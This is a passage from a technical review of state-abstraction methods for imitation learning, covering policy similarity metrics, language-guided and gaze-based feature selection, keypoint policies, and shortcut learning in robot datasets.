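Bisimulation compares states partly by their rewards, which an imitator often doesn't have. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, keep its recursive form but compare actions instead. Their policy similarity metric (PSM) defines the distance between states x and y as

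d(x, y) = D(π*(x), π*(y)) + γ · W_d(P*(· | x), P*(· | y)).

Here π* is the optimal policy, D measures how much its action probabilities differ between the two states, and γ is the discount factor. P* gives the probabilities of the next state under π*. W_d is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one set of probabilities into the other. If each state has only one possible successor, W_d is the distance between the two successors, and the PSM adds up all present and future differences in action probabilities, giving later ones less weight.

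They illustrate the PSM with a game in which a block moves right and has to jump at a specific distance from an obstacle. Suppose the block should jump in three steps from state x and in four from state y. The correct action in both states is currently "right", so an action-preserving abstraction may merge them. The PSM distinguishes them because the correct actions will differ after three steps and again after four. The PSM distance between them is γ³ + γ⁴, or about 1.39 when γ is 0.9. If the block is equally far from the obstacle in two states, their PSM distance is zero, even if the obstacles are in different places and the floors are at different heights.

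Agarwal and colleagues prove that if an agent in a new environment copies the optimal action from the nearest state in a familiar one, its total discounted disagreement with the optimal policy is at most (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the PSM distance from the starting state to its nearest familiar state. Computing that distance requires the new environment's optimal policy, so they compute the PSM only between training environments and train a network to give similar codes to states that are close under the PSM.

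Each state in one optimal run is paired with the closest state, by PSM distance, in a run from another environment. A contrastive loss pulls the codes of paired states together and pushes other codes away, less strongly when the PSM distance is small. Training adds this loss to the ordinary imitation loss.

The jumping game has 286 tasks, one for each combination of 26 obstacle positions and 11 floor heights. The agent learned from images of 18 tasks, with one jump in each, and was tested on the other 268. The 18 were spread widely over the grid of tasks, packed into a narrow part of it, or chosen at random. RandConv is a data augmentation method that randomly changes how the images look. The table gives the share of test tasks solved, averaged over 100 runs.

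| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | 17.8% | 10.2% | 9.3% |
| PSM embeddings | 33.6% | 9.3% | 37.7% |
| RandConv | 50.7% | 33.7% | 71.3% |
| RandConv with reward-based bisimulation | 41.4% | 17.4% | 33.4% |
| RandConv with PSM embeddings | 87.0% | 52.4% | 83.4% |

Reward-based bisimulation made augmentation worse on every grid. Agarwal and colleagues found that it grouped states by their distance from the start, although the right time to jump depends on the distance from the obstacle. This is evidence against the plain form of the second view, which holds that similar rewards and transitions are enough to group states together.

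The way the network learned the codes mattered as much as the metric. Fitting the codes to PSM distances with a simpler method gave only 17.5% success on the wide grid, well below augmentation alone. All the methods were tuned on tasks from the wide grid, but the PSM embeddings gave large gains on the other two grids as well.

Another of their tests resembles the driver's lamp example. They added distractor features to a simple control problem, and these features predicted the optimal action during training but not afterwards. Every method solved the two training environments. With new distractors, merging states with a PSM distance near zero gave almost optimal results, while the three other methods did very badly.

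The PSM requires a good policy in each training environment, but not a perfect one. Policies that took the wrong action up to 40% of the time still gave useful distances, provided the agent itself imitated the optimal actions. A bigger limitation for the second view is that the PSM keeps only the consequences that show up in later actions. If the driver never reacts to a wet road, the distance between wet and dry states can be zero, and the abstraction is no better for planning a safe stop than one from the first view.

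### Predicting the next state

Nachum and Yang (2021), in *Provable Representation Learning for Imitation with Contrastive Fourier Features*, learn the abstraction from other recordings of the same environment, which need not come from the expert. Their φ has to keep enough for a model P_φ to predict the real next state from φ(s) and the action. The error they minimise for transitions is

J_T(φ)² = ½ · E[ D_KL( P(· | s, a) ‖ P_φ(· | φ(s), a) ) ],

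with a similar term for rewards if the data include them. They then freeze φ and clone the expert on top of it.

Their main theorem bounds the difference in performance between the learner and the expert by two terms. One grows with the model's error and with the mismatch between the states in the extra data and those the expert visits. The other measures how far the learner is from the expert's *average* behaviour in each abstract state. The theorem doesn't require the expert to act alike in the states that φ merges, which is the condition Sun and colleagues added.

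Suppose a display in the car shows a new random digit at every step, and the driver has a habit of braking on a 7. The digit doesn't help predict the next state, so φ can drop it. The clone then brakes at random, about as often as the driver does out of habit. Its actions differ from the driver's on many steps, but it earns the same total reward on average because braking has the same effect whatever the digit.

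The model has to predict the whole next state, whereas many practical versions of bisimulation predict only the next abstract state. Nachum and Yang show why with a process of six states in which the only reward comes from going left in s₄. Their example φ merges s₄ with s₁, which the expert never visits. On data from the expert's states, this φ predicts every reward and every next abstract state perfectly. But it does not distinguish arriving in s₁ from arriving in s₄, and a clone built on it does much worse than the expert. An exact bisimulation over all states would keep s₁ and s₄ separate because their rewards differ. The problem comes from checking the conditions only on the states in the data.

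To avoid generating whole images, they use a contrastive loss:

½ · E‖φ(s) − g(s′, a)‖² + log E_s̃ exp( −‖φ(s) − g(s̃, a)‖² / 2 ).

The network g turns a possible next state and an action into a code. The first term pulls φ(s) towards the code of the state that actually came next, and the second pushes it away from the codes of randomly drawn states s̃. A variant adds a fixed layer of random cosine functions, called Fourier features, so that even a very simple policy on top of φ has a guarantee.

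They tested both versions on 60 Atari games. For each game, they trained φ on 50 million steps from a reinforcement learner's training, and the policy on 10,000 steps from near the end of that training. Both versions improved on plain cloning by more than 40% on over half of the games. Two methods that predict only the next abstract state gave little improvement when φ was trained separately. They did better when φ was trained alongside the policy, but still did worse than the contrastive methods.

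The extra data were about as helpful as such data can be. There were 5,000 times as many extra steps as demonstration steps, and both came from the same recordings, so φ had already been trained on the states that the policy needed.

### Predicting the action between two states

A third objective runs the prediction backwards. An inverse dynamics model receives the observations before and after an action and has to say which action came between them. Brandfonbrener, Nachum and Bruna (2023), in *Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation*, compare it directly with cloning as a way to learn φ:

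- **Inverse dynamics:** minimise E[(a − f(φ(o), φ(o′)))²].
- **Cloning:** minimise E[(a − π(φ(o)))²].

Here o and o′ are successive observations, and f and π are small networks on top of φ.

They pretrain φ on demonstrations of many tasks, without task labels. Suppose some experts go left from the middle of a room to reach one goal and others go right to reach another. A cloning network is given the same observation with opposite actions, so it can only predict their average and learns little from either. An inverse model is also given the next observation, which shows where the robot ended up and so reveals the action whatever the goal was. To infer the action this way, φ has to encode the robot's position. In their theoretical analysis, they also find that the hidden task can confound cloning, and that models that predict the next observation may need much more data.

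The experiments covered six sets of simulated tasks, from moving a point to a goal to handling objects with a robot arm. By default, φ was pretrained on 450 to 10,000 demonstrations. It was then frozen, and a small policy was trained on top of it with 2 to 10 demonstrations of one task. Inverse dynamics was the only pretraining method that consistently beat training a new network from images on those few demonstrations. The alternatives were cloning, predicting the next observation, and two image encoders trained on outside data. Inverse dynamics had its largest advantage when there were the fewest demonstrations of the new task, and it gained the most from additional pretraining data. On tasks like those in pretraining, it matched a policy that received the simulator's true state.

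These results support using inverse dynamics when the data mix many goals, but they don't show that it keeps everything an imitator needs. The driving example suggests it may not. The dashboard lamp records the previous action, so the lamp in the *next* observation reveals the current action perfectly. An encoder that keeps only the lamp therefore has no inverse-dynamics error, but a policy trained on it gets no information about the traffic light. Even without the lamp, a change in speed might reveal the action just as well, so the objective again wouldn't require φ to keep the light. By contrast, a model that predicts the next state from the current state and the action can drop the current lamp.

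An inverse model also depends on the policy that produced the data. Sun and colleagues write it as P(a | x, x′) ∝ P(x′ | x, a) · P(a | x), where the last factor is that policy. If a car is stuck against a kerb, braking and going lead to the same next state, so the best guess is whichever action that driver usually takes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues have the experts' actions, so their inverse model is well defined, but training the same way on someone else's driving could give a different φ.

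### What the finer abstraction costs

Suppose one of the driver's ten features is whether the fuel gauge reads low. The first view drops this feature because it doesn't affect whether the driver brakes. The second view keeps it because a car that runs out of fuel stops moving, and so must also keep whatever affects fuel use, such as the air conditioning. The light, the pedestrian, the wet road, the gauge and the air conditioning together give 32 abstract states, although four would be enough to copy the driver.

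Predicting the whole next state requires φ to keep even more information. A radio that is on usually stays on, so φ has to record whether the radio is on to predict its next state, even though the radio affects nothing else. A network with a short code can't keep everything, and may use its limited space for whatever is easiest to predict.

Supporters reply that expert demonstrations don't have to supply all the data this requires. Any recording of the car, even of bad drivers or random actions, can show how fuel and wet roads affect it. Nachum and Yang's method doesn't even need rewards in the extra data if the reward depends only on the state. The Atari results show how much such data can help when demonstrations are scarce.

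The reply works better for learning φ than for learning a policy from it. In Nachum and Yang's bound for a policy that learns each abstract state separately, the error from having few demonstrations grows with √(|S_φ| · |A| / N), where |S_φ| is the number of abstract states, |A| the number of actions, and N the number of demonstration steps. Going from four abstract states to 32 therefore takes eight times as many demonstration steps to keep that error the same, however much other data was used to learn φ. A neural network can do better by treating similar abstract states alike, but then it has to learn from the demonstrations that the fuel gauge doesn't matter for braking.

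The extra data must also include the states the expert visits. If nobody recorded the car on a wet road, the data can't show that wet and dry roads differ, and φ may merge them as it would under the first view.

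## Third view: take the relevant features from language, gaze or known objects

Suppose a person gives a robot a single demonstration by steering it to an orange on a table and having it carry the orange to a user. The person may have been teaching it to fetch an object, to fetch an orange, or to bring this particular user an orange, and the demonstration fits all three. Supporters of the third view conclude that the robot needs knowledge from outside the demonstrations to tell which task was meant.

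Neither of the first two views offers an easy way to choose the relevant features. If the fetched object never varies in kind, colour or size, a learner can keep any of the eight combinations of these features and predict the expert's actions equally well. Backward removal would drop all three, because predictions are just as accurate without them. A model of consequences can predict what happens when the robot grips an orange or a drill, but not which of them the user wanted. More demonstrations help only if they vary in ways that rule out some of the possible goals. If the expert fetches an orange and then a lemon, the goal can't be "fetch an orange", but it could still be "fetch a fruit" or "fetch something edible".

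A person who hears "bring me a fruit" knows that a lemon will do and a drill won't. But the instruction doesn't replace the demonstration, because how fast to move and where to hand over the fruit are easier to show than to describe.

### Language-Guided Abstraction

Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, get this outside knowledge from a language model. The user describes the task in a sentence ℓ, and their method, Language-Guided Abstraction (LGA), computes the abstract state in three steps:

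1. **Describe the scene in text.** A vision model divides the image into objects and names them, which gives a list of objects and their positions.
2. **Select the relevant features.** A language model reads the list and the sentence ℓ, and keeps only what matters for the task.
3. **Render a masked image.** Pixels that belong to a selected object become one, and all other pixels become zero.

The policy then learns by ordinary cloning on the masked images:

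L = E[ ‖π(φ(s, ℓ)) − a‖² ].

Behaviour cloning from commands usually minimises E[‖π(s, ℓ) − a‖²], where the policy π receives the full image s and the command ℓ, and a is the expert's action. If every demonstration has the same command, the policy can't learn how the command should affect its actions, so it can't make use of a new one. The LGA policy never receives the command. A new command instead changes the mask, which the policy has already learned to act on.

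They tested LGA in VIMA, a simulated tabletop with a robot arm, 29 types of object and 81 colours and textures. The robot had to pick up an object and place it, rotate an object, or sweep one object while avoiding another. They used GPT-4 as the language model and asked it a separate yes-or-no question about each candidate object type and colour. The table lists the methods they compared.

| Method | Who selects the features | What the policy receives |
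|---|---|---|
| LGA | GPT-4 | mask |
| LGA-HILL | GPT-4, then a person corrects the list | mask |
| Human | a person | mask |
| LGA-S | GPT-4 | mask and full image |
| LGA-L | GPT-4 | the selected features in words, without a mask |
| GCBC-DART | nobody | full image and command, with noise added to the demonstrations |
| GCBC-SEG | nobody | full image, outlines of all objects, and command |

The first experiment covered 13 commands, such as "bring me the red heart" and "bring me something to drink water out of". Each policy was trained on 10 to 50 demonstrations and tested on 20 scenes. Policies that used LGA, LGA-HILL or human-selected features beat the cloning baselines at every number of demonstrations. One of those baselines, GCBC-SEG, also received the outlines of the objects, so the outlines alone don't explain the difference. Eighteen people spent significantly less time on the feature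 lists with GPT-4's help than when they typed the lists themselves.

The number of demonstrations saved is hard to interpret, because Peng and colleagues used the feature list both to build the mask and to decide which objects would appear in the training scenes. For "something that can hold water", they drew target objects from pans, bowls and containers, and a program then produced the demonstrations. A good list therefore gave the learner better-suited examples as well as a better mask. A user who has already recorded some demonstrations would benefit only from the mask.

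Two further experiments changed the test conditions. In one, the policies learned from 50 demonstrations with, for example, red and blue objects, and were then tested with pink objects or an additional distractor. In the other, each training scene contained one candidate object, such as a tomato or an apple, while the test scenes contained both and some commands were new. LGA did better than GCBC-DART in both experiments. LGA-L did worse than the versions with a mask, presumably because words such as "red heart" don't specify where the heart is.

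They also taught Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, to bring fruit and to throw away a drink, using one demonstration of each task. For example, after seeing a person throw away a soda can, the robot had to throw away a water bottle placed among distractors. Peng and colleagues report consistent success but give no success rates. The policy chose its whole sequence of actions from the first image, so these trials don't test how well the abstraction works while the scene is changing. Most failures occurred because the vision model found an object but described it badly.

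That kind of failure couldn't happen in VIMA, since the simulator supplied perfect outlines and names. The "true" list of features for each task was also less reliable than that word suggests, because three of the authors wrote it. For "a consonant with a warm color on it", their list leaves out the letter T, which GPT-4 included. GPT-4 left out brick, magma and tiger textures, and it included dark red and green stripes but not red and green ones. For a vowel with multiple colours, it included plain yellow.

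The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. Newer systems also use the model for more than listing features. *PEEK* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to produce both a mask and a path for the robot's hand to follow. Using both raised success by 40.1% over the base policy, by 20.8% over masks alone and by 7.9% over paths alone. The paths helped more than the masks, which suggests that much of a large model's value to a robot comes from guidance on what to do, and only part from selecting features.

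### Preferences the user did not mention

Even a better language model can't select a feature that nothing in the command suggests. Suppose a user says "throw away the can" and always steers the robot around a drill on the floor. The drill has no obvious connection with cans, so LGA removes it from the image, and the robot may walk over it.

Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, use the demonstrations to find such omissions. Their method, PLGA, looks for two demonstrations that start from the same abstract state but proceed differently:

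φ(s, ℓ) = φ(s′, ℓ) and ‖τ − τ′‖² > κ.

Here τ and τ′ are the two recorded runs, s and s′ are their starting scenes, and κ is a threshold set to 0.2. Such a pair is evidence that φ has merged states in which the expert acts differently, which an action-preserving abstraction is not allowed to do.

PLGA then prompts GPT-4 with both scenes, the command and the fact that the behaviour differed. GPT-4 generates several preferences that could explain the difference, such as "avoid electronics", and gives each a probability. If the entropy of these probabilities exceeds 1 bit, no preference stands out and PLGA queries the user. Otherwise, it adds the most probable preference to the command and selects the features again. For example, probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% have an entropy of 0.92 bits, so PLGA would adopt the first preference. Three equally likely preferences have an entropy of 1.58 bits,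 so it would query the user.

In nine simulated scenarios, GPT-4 had to infer a common preference, such as avoiding a hot stove while sweeping food into a sink. PLGA tended to do better than LGA and plain cloning, but the difference was statistically significant in only four scenarios. Each evaluation used five test scenes. The training data also suited the method unusually well, with ten demonstrations in which the relevant feature was present and ten in which it was absent.

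Twelve people then took part in a study of personal preferences, such as a favourite food, which GPT-4 couldn't be expected to guess. Policies that used their answers significantly outperformed plain LGA. On the Spot robot, the demonstrations went around a drill but straight over a shirt, and the robot then avoided a laptop that appeared in none of them. Cloning alone gives no basis for treating a laptop like a drill, so this example illustrates what the language model adds.

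PLGA can detect a preference only if that preference changed the user's behaviour in the recorded demonstrations. If no drill was ever in the way, there is no pair of demonstrations to compare, and the mask still excludes drills.

### Where the expert looks

Gaze can indicate which features are relevant even when the user doesn't think to mention them. A driver who brakes for a red light usually looks at the light, not at the dashboard lamp. An eye tracker can record this during the demonstration without giving the driver extra work.

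Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, use gaze to counter causal confusion, such as relying on the lamp instead of the light. For each video frame i, they turn the recorded gaze points (x, y) into a mask:

ḡᵢ = Σⱼ α^|j| · N( (xᵢ₊ⱼ, yᵢ₊ⱼ), γ²β^(−2|j|) I ), with j running from −k to k.

Each term is a round, blurred spot centred on a gaze point. Both α and β are below 1, so spots from frames further away in time are fainter and wider. The sum includes past frames because people remember what they have just looked at, and future frames because people often look next at what is about to matter. Scaling ḡᵢ to lie between 0 and 1 gives the final mask gᵢ.

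The policy's image encoder ψ turns an image oᵢ into a grid of internal activations. A fixed calculation G averages their absolute sizes at each location and rescales the result to the size of the image, which gives a rough map of where the network responds most. Training then minimises

L = L_BC + λ · (1/NM) Σᵢ ‖G(ψ(oᵢ)) − gᵢ‖²,

where L_BC is the ordinary cloning loss, N the number of frames, M the number of pixels in a mask and λ the weight on gaze. The second term rewards the network for responding where the expert looked and penalises it for responding elsewhere. It affects only training, so the finished policy needs no eye tracker. GABRIL doesn't remove anything from the image, which makes it a softer kind of abstraction than LGA's mask.

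Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games. They trained policies on the normal games and on altered versions that also showed the player's previous action on screen, much like the lamp in the driving example. The table gives the average change in score relative to plain cloning on the same version of the games.

| Method | Normal games | Previous action on screen |
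|---|---|---|
| ViSaRL: gaze map added to the full image | −11.8% | −1.4% |
| AGIL: full image and gaze-masked image in parallel | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| OREO: hides whole objects at random, without gaze | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GMD: gaze decides which activations to drop | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GMD with GABRIL | 22.7% | 32.7% |

On the normal games, OREO, which uses no gaze data, did as well as GABRIL. Gaze helped more when the previous action was shown on the screen, but it didn't solve the problem. Adding this display lowered plain cloning's score by about 30% on average across the 15 games, and GABRIL's by about 22%. In *DemonAttack*, both scores fell by more than 60%.

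The driving experiments used 200 demonstrations of ten tasks in the CARLA simulator, 71 minutes in all. GABRIL improved on cloning's driving score by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. In two of the Atari games, it still did reasonably well when only 20% of the recordings included gaze data.

The theory behind GABRIL assumes that features irrelevant to the decision don't affect the expert's gaze. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that experts get distracted, and note that the method isn't designed for confusion over time, where a policy infers the previous action from a series of observations and repeats it. For example, if the car's motion reveals that the driver was already braking, the learner can use that motion even while it attends to the road ahead.

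*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) extends the use of gaze from games to robots. It recorded 20 people giving 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks with a real two-armed robot. The operators watched the robot's camera images on a screen with an eye tracker, so the gaze points were already in the robot's view. As in GABRIL, an extra loss pulled the policy's visual attention towards the gaze points during training only. Over 18 tasks with 100 trials each, average success rose from 48.1% to 58.6%.

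The gain depended heavily on the weight of the gaze loss. On six of the tasks, the policy without gaze succeeded 59.5% of the time. A weight of 0.001 raised this to 73.5%, but 0.01 lowered it to 58.0% and 10 to 38.0%. Much of the benefit was available without an eye tracker, since attention targets from an existing gaze-estimation model gave 67.2%. Targets fixed on the middle of the image gave 55.5%, so simply concentrating the policy's attention wasn't enough.

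Half of the 18-task trials altered the scene, for instance by moving objects or adding distractors. These changes lowered performance by 15.5 percentage points for the policy without gaze and by 16.5 for the policy with gaze. Gaze made the robot better at the tasks in both altered and unaltered scenes, but this comparison does not indicate that it made the robot less sensitive to changes in the scene.

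### Known objects, points and predicates

A designer who knows which objects a task involves can give the policy their positions and leave out the image altogether. In Haldar and Pinto (2025), in *Point Policy*, the positions are those of keypoints, chosen spots such as the neck of a bottle or the corner of a towel. The robot learns from videos of human hands in five steps:

1. A person picks one video of the task and marks the important points on its first frame, which takes a few seconds.
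2. A vision model finds the matching points in the first frame of every other video, and a second model tracks them from there.
3. Two camera views fix each point's position in three dimensions. A hand detector does the same for the thumb and index finger, whose positions are converted into points on an imaginary robot gripper.
4. The policy receives the recent positions of the object and gripper points and predicts where the gripper points should go next.
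5. Geometry turns the predicted points into a movement of the real gripper.

The marking step comes from *P3-PO* (2024), which used it with demonstrations on a robot. The policy receives no information about colour, texture or background, so a blue bottle and a green one in the same place give it the same input.

Haldar and Pinto collected 190 human demonstrations of eight tasks, such as folding a towel and putting a bottle on a rack. The robot succeeded in 106 of 120 trials with familiar objects, or 88%, and in 82 of 110 with new ones. When they added clutter to the background on three tasks, success fell from 54 to 50 trials out of 60 with familiar objects, and from 49 to 43 with new ones.

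Cloning from images succeeded in one trial out of 120, but this is weak evidence about abstraction because the image policies had seen only human hands and then had to control a robot gripper, which looks nothing like a hand. Keypoints remove that difference as well as the irrelevant details. A more informative comparison kept the keypoints but measured their depth with the camera's own sensor instead of from two views. On the three tasks tested this way, success fell from 90% to zero because the policy received the right features too inaccurately to use them.

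Someone still has to choose the points, and *MatchingPolicy* (2026) argues that a fixed choice can limit how well a policy adapts to new scenes. Several groups have automated the choice. *Dexterous Point Policy* (2026) describes Point Bridge, an extension of Point Policy that uses vision-language models to find the points on relevant objects. *KeyGen* (2026) learns keypoints without labels. Its policies were trained on one object per task and then tested on twelve unseen objects of the same category. When the known objects appeared in new positions and orientations, the policies' success remained stable, while that of the other methods dropped sharply.

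Zhang, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *ATK*, return to the first view for this step. They scatter candidate points over an image, track them through the demonstrations, and train a mask together with the policy:

min −E[ log π(a | selected points) ] + α · (number of points kept).

The penalty removes points that don't help predict the expert's action and points that the tracker keeps losing. The only outside knowledge ATK uses is that tracked points are a good way to describe the scene, and it selects among them using the demonstrations. It can also fail in the same way as methods from the first view, because the mask can keep a point that is only correlated with the expert's action.

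*From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) combines the two sources in a similar way but uses predicates instead of points. A predicate is a property or relation that is either true or false of particular objects, as in "the cup is in the sink". A vision-language model proposes a large set of predicates that might matter and judges from camera images whether each one holds. An optimisation procedure uses a handful of short demonstrations to build a model of the task from a small subset of these predicates. Given a new goal, the robot describes the current scene with these predicates and searches for a sequence of skills that reaches the goal.

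Two scenes have the same abstract state if the same selected predicates are true in both. Because the robot plans, the predicates have to capture what each skill requires and what it changes, as in the second view. A few short demonstrations can then be enough for the robot to perform longer tasks with new goals, provided it already has the low-level skills. Those skills deal with details that no predicate expresses, such as the exact angle of a handle.

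### When the outside source is wrong

An outside source can be wrong about which features matter, and the learner may be unable to detect the error. If the language model omits an obstacle, LGA deletes the obstacle from the image, and no number of demonstrations can teach the policy to avoid it. The same thing happens in the driving example when φ keeps the light but drops the pedestrian. Haldar and Pinto acknowledge a similar weakness in keypoints, which lose the surrounding context that a robot needs to move through clutter.

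Gaze can miss relevant features for a different reason. Banayeeanzade and colleagues size their mask to match the fovea, the small central part of the eye that sees sharply. But a driver can notice a pedestrian stepping off the kerb at the edge of vision and brake without looking straight at them. The mask is then close to zero where the pedestrian is, so the gaze loss discourages the network from responding there. The cloning loss has the opposite effect, because the pedestrian helps to predict the braking, so the policy may recover the feature if λ is small. This may partly explain why weighting gaze heavily did so much harm in GazeAct.

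A person can review the selected features before training, as in LGA-HILL, and add the missing drill or remove an object that the language model included by mistake. But every new task then needs another review, which gives up some of the automation that made the method attractive. Review also brought little benefit in the VIMA tests, where LGA and LGA-HILL performed about equally well. Peng and colleagues still recommend review for high-stakes decisions and personal preferences.

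In the PLGA study, participants found correcting a feature list much more frustrating and laborious than stating a preference in words. A reviewer can easily miss an omission in a long list that looks mostly right, and even the experimenters forgot the letter T. People can also give feedback after watching a policy fail, when the missing feature may be more obvious.

The other reply is to give the policy the full state as well as the abstract one, as LGA-S does. The mask then becomes a hint about where to look. If the mask omits the pedestrian, the policy can still find them in the image and learn from the demonstrations to brake.

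A policy that receives the full state is no longer guaranteed to ignore everything outside the mask. It can again depend on the dashboard lamp. The set of possible policies is as large as it was without the abstraction, so the bound on the number of demonstrations no longer improves. Learning to avoid an obstacle that the mask omits also takes as many examples as it would without the mask.

It is unclear how much this lowers performance in practice. In VIMA, both LGA and LGA-S handled changed scenes and ambiguous commands better than GCBC-DART. However, according to the paper's main text, the LGA policy receives only the mask, while the appendix describes a network that receives both the mask and the full image. If the appendix is right, the LGA policy also had the full state, so its results don't show how well a policy can do with the mask alone. In the Atari tests, the two methods that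 supplied gaze information alongside the full image did worse than GABRIL, and ViSaRL did worse than plain cloning, so a policy won't necessarily use an accurate hint well.

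## Fourth view: leave the learner's input whole and change the demonstrations

A policy that receives the full state can respond to a pedestrian that a mask would leave out, but it can also learn to rely on a misleading feature. Supporters of the fourth view would prevent this by changing the demonstrations. If the demonstrations vary enough that no irrelevant feature correlates with the expert's actions, such features won't help a network predict those actions. Training should then lead the network to use the right features without anyone specifying φ.

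Their best argument is that if a hand-set φ drops something relevant, it limits how good the policy can get, however many demonstrations the policy learns from. A policy that sees the full input has no such limit. It may need more demonstrations at first, but each one can still teach it something the designer of φ didn't think of.

Recording demonstrations in many places also varies factors that nobody has listed. A new kitchen has different light, worktops and clutter, and the person recording there doesn't need to know which of these might mislead a robot.

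### Policies that ignore the instruction

The largest robot datasets are far from this ideal. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied Open X-Embodiment (OXE), which combines over a million robot recordings from many separately collected parts. In a simulator, they told three policies trained on OXE to "put the spoon on the towel", an instruction from the part called Bridge. All three picked up a Coke can instead, a task found only in another part, RT-1.

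Xing and colleagues call this shortcut learning, meaning reliance on features irrelevant to the task. It is a form of causal confusion in which the policy responds to the scene's appearance instead of the instruction. They attribute it to too little variety within each part of the data and too little overlap between parts.

To measure variety, they used pretrained vision networks to turn the first image of each recording into a vector of length 1. The diversity of a part Dᵢ is

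diversity(Dᵢ) = 1 / E[ exp(−t‖x − y‖²) ],

where x and y are vectors drawn at random from Dᵢ. It equals 1 if all the images are identical. With t = 20, a pair at a squared distance of 0.1 adds 0.14 to the average, and a pair at 0.5 adds only 0.00005, so the measure mostly depends on how many images are nearly the same. The disparity between parts uses the same formula, but takes x and y from different parts and averages over all pairs of parts.

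All 27 parts they examined were much less diverse than common image datasets. Even DROID, a recent part whose creators aimed for variety, was several orders of magnitude less diverse. Most parts contain fewer than ten tasks, and only 165 of the 182,158 tasks occur in more than one part. The result for disparity depends on t. OXE is more fragmented than the image datasets at high values of t, which count only close matches, but less fragmented at low values, because most of its robots work at indoor tables and their images are all broadly similar.

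### Why variety needs overlap

Xing and colleagues use a simple model to connect these properties to shortcuts. Let u be what the task depends on, such as the object and the instruction, and let v be something irrelevant, such as the camera's viewpoint. The dataset has two equal halves with no value of u or v in common. Within each half, u and v are independent. Their proposition follows in three steps, with all entropies in bits:

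1. It takes one bit to say which half a recording comes from, and then the average entropy within the halves to say which value it has. So H(u) = 1 + ½[H(u₁) + H(u₂)], and likewise for v.
2. The viewpoint reveals which half the recording comes from, and nothing else about the task. So the mutual information I(u; v) is exactly 1 bit.
3. The normalised mutual information is 2I(u; v) / [H(u) + H(v)]. With C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂), this is 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4).

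The table gives three cases, in each of which tasks and viewpoints are equally varied.

| Tasks and viewpoints in each half | C | Normalised mutual information | Raw mutual information | Uncertainty about the task once the viewpoint is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 0 | 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 4 of each | 8 | 0.33 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 16 of each | 16 | 0.2 | 1 bit | 4 bits |

Diversity without overlap leaves the shortcut available, because the viewpoint identifies the half just as reliably with 16 tasks as with one. The raw mutual information stays at one bit throughout. The normalised figure falls only because the total information grows, so its fall does not support Xing and colleagues' conclusion that diversity weakens the false correlation.

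More tasks do make the shortcut less sufficient. With one task per half, the viewpoint settles what to do. With 16, the policy has to read the instruction to choose among them. A short derivation in *APT* (2026) gives the cost of ignoring the instruction, measured as extra training loss:

0 ≤ H(action | image) − H(action | image, instruction) ≤ H(instruction | image).

If the image determines the instruction, the right-hand side is zero and a policy can ignore instructions without increasing its training loss. If 16 equally common instructions go with the same image, ignoring them can increase the loss by up to 4 bits.

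Variety in the viewpoint alone has no such effect. If each half has one task and 16 viewpoints, C is also 8 and the normalised figure is also 0.33, but the viewpoint still determines the task completely. C adds together two kinds of variety with different effects, so it is a poor guide to whether a policy will take the shortcut.

A second proposition covers halves that overlap. Let K be the sum, over all values that occur in both halves, of their frequencies in the two halves. K ranges from 0 for no overlap to 4 for complete overlap. The proposed bound on the normalised mutual information is (4 − K) / (C + 4 − K). With C = 8, the bound is 0.33 at K = 0, 0.2 at K = 2 and 0 at K = 4.

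The proof works only if each shared value is equally common in both halves, which the proposition doesn't require. Suppose both halves contain the same two tasks and two viewpoints, but task A and viewpoint A each make up 99% of the first half and 1% of the second. K is then 4 and the bound is zero, yet the viewpoint still carries 0.86 bits of information about the task. The theory therefore needs more overlap than a few recordings of the missing combinations provide.

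### Breaking the link between scene and task

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas on LIBERO tasks in which a robot puts a bowl on a red plate. The tasks differ in where the bowl starts, which the instruction states. Each training set had two parts, each pairing its own range of camera angles with its own bowl positions. The test swapped these pairings, so a policy that told the tasks apart by camera angle would reach for the wrong place.

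Each task had 200 demonstrations, made by showing each of 50 recorded movements from four angles. People watched videos of the tests and gave each trial a shortcut score: 1 if the robot clearly attempted the wrong task, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it attempted the right one. The three policies were Diffusion Policy, which receives no instruction; MiniVLA, which receives one; and π0 ("pi-zero"), a stronger instruction-following policy pretrained on large robot datasets.

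In the hardest settings, all three policies, including the pretrained π0, relied entirely on the shortcut and never succeeded on the swapped combinations. Widening the two ranges of angles or moving them closer together reduced this reliance and raised success above zero for all three. Using up to five bowl positions per part instead of one helped the two policies that take instructions as input, but not Diffusion Policy.

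These tests can't fully separate the effects of variety and overlap. Widening a range around a fixed centre also brings its edge closer to the other range, so the test angles become more familiar to the learner.

Another test shows how variety can do harm. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each of ten tasks its own, MiniVLA's success on new combinations dropped to zero. The camera angle had carried 1 bit of information about the task when five tasks shared each viewpoint, but with ten viewpoints it carried 3.3 bits, enough to identify the task.

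They then used a real robot arm and fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations of moving one object, all from the left camera, and 20 of moving another, all from the right. Both objects were on the table in every demonstration. The table shows the results of swapping the cameras, with ten trials per condition.

| Data for fine-tuning π0 | Shortcut score | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Two target objects, each with its own camera | 0.6 | 20% |
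| The same, plus generated images from the other camera's viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |
| The same two targets, plus a third with both cameras | 0 | 75% |

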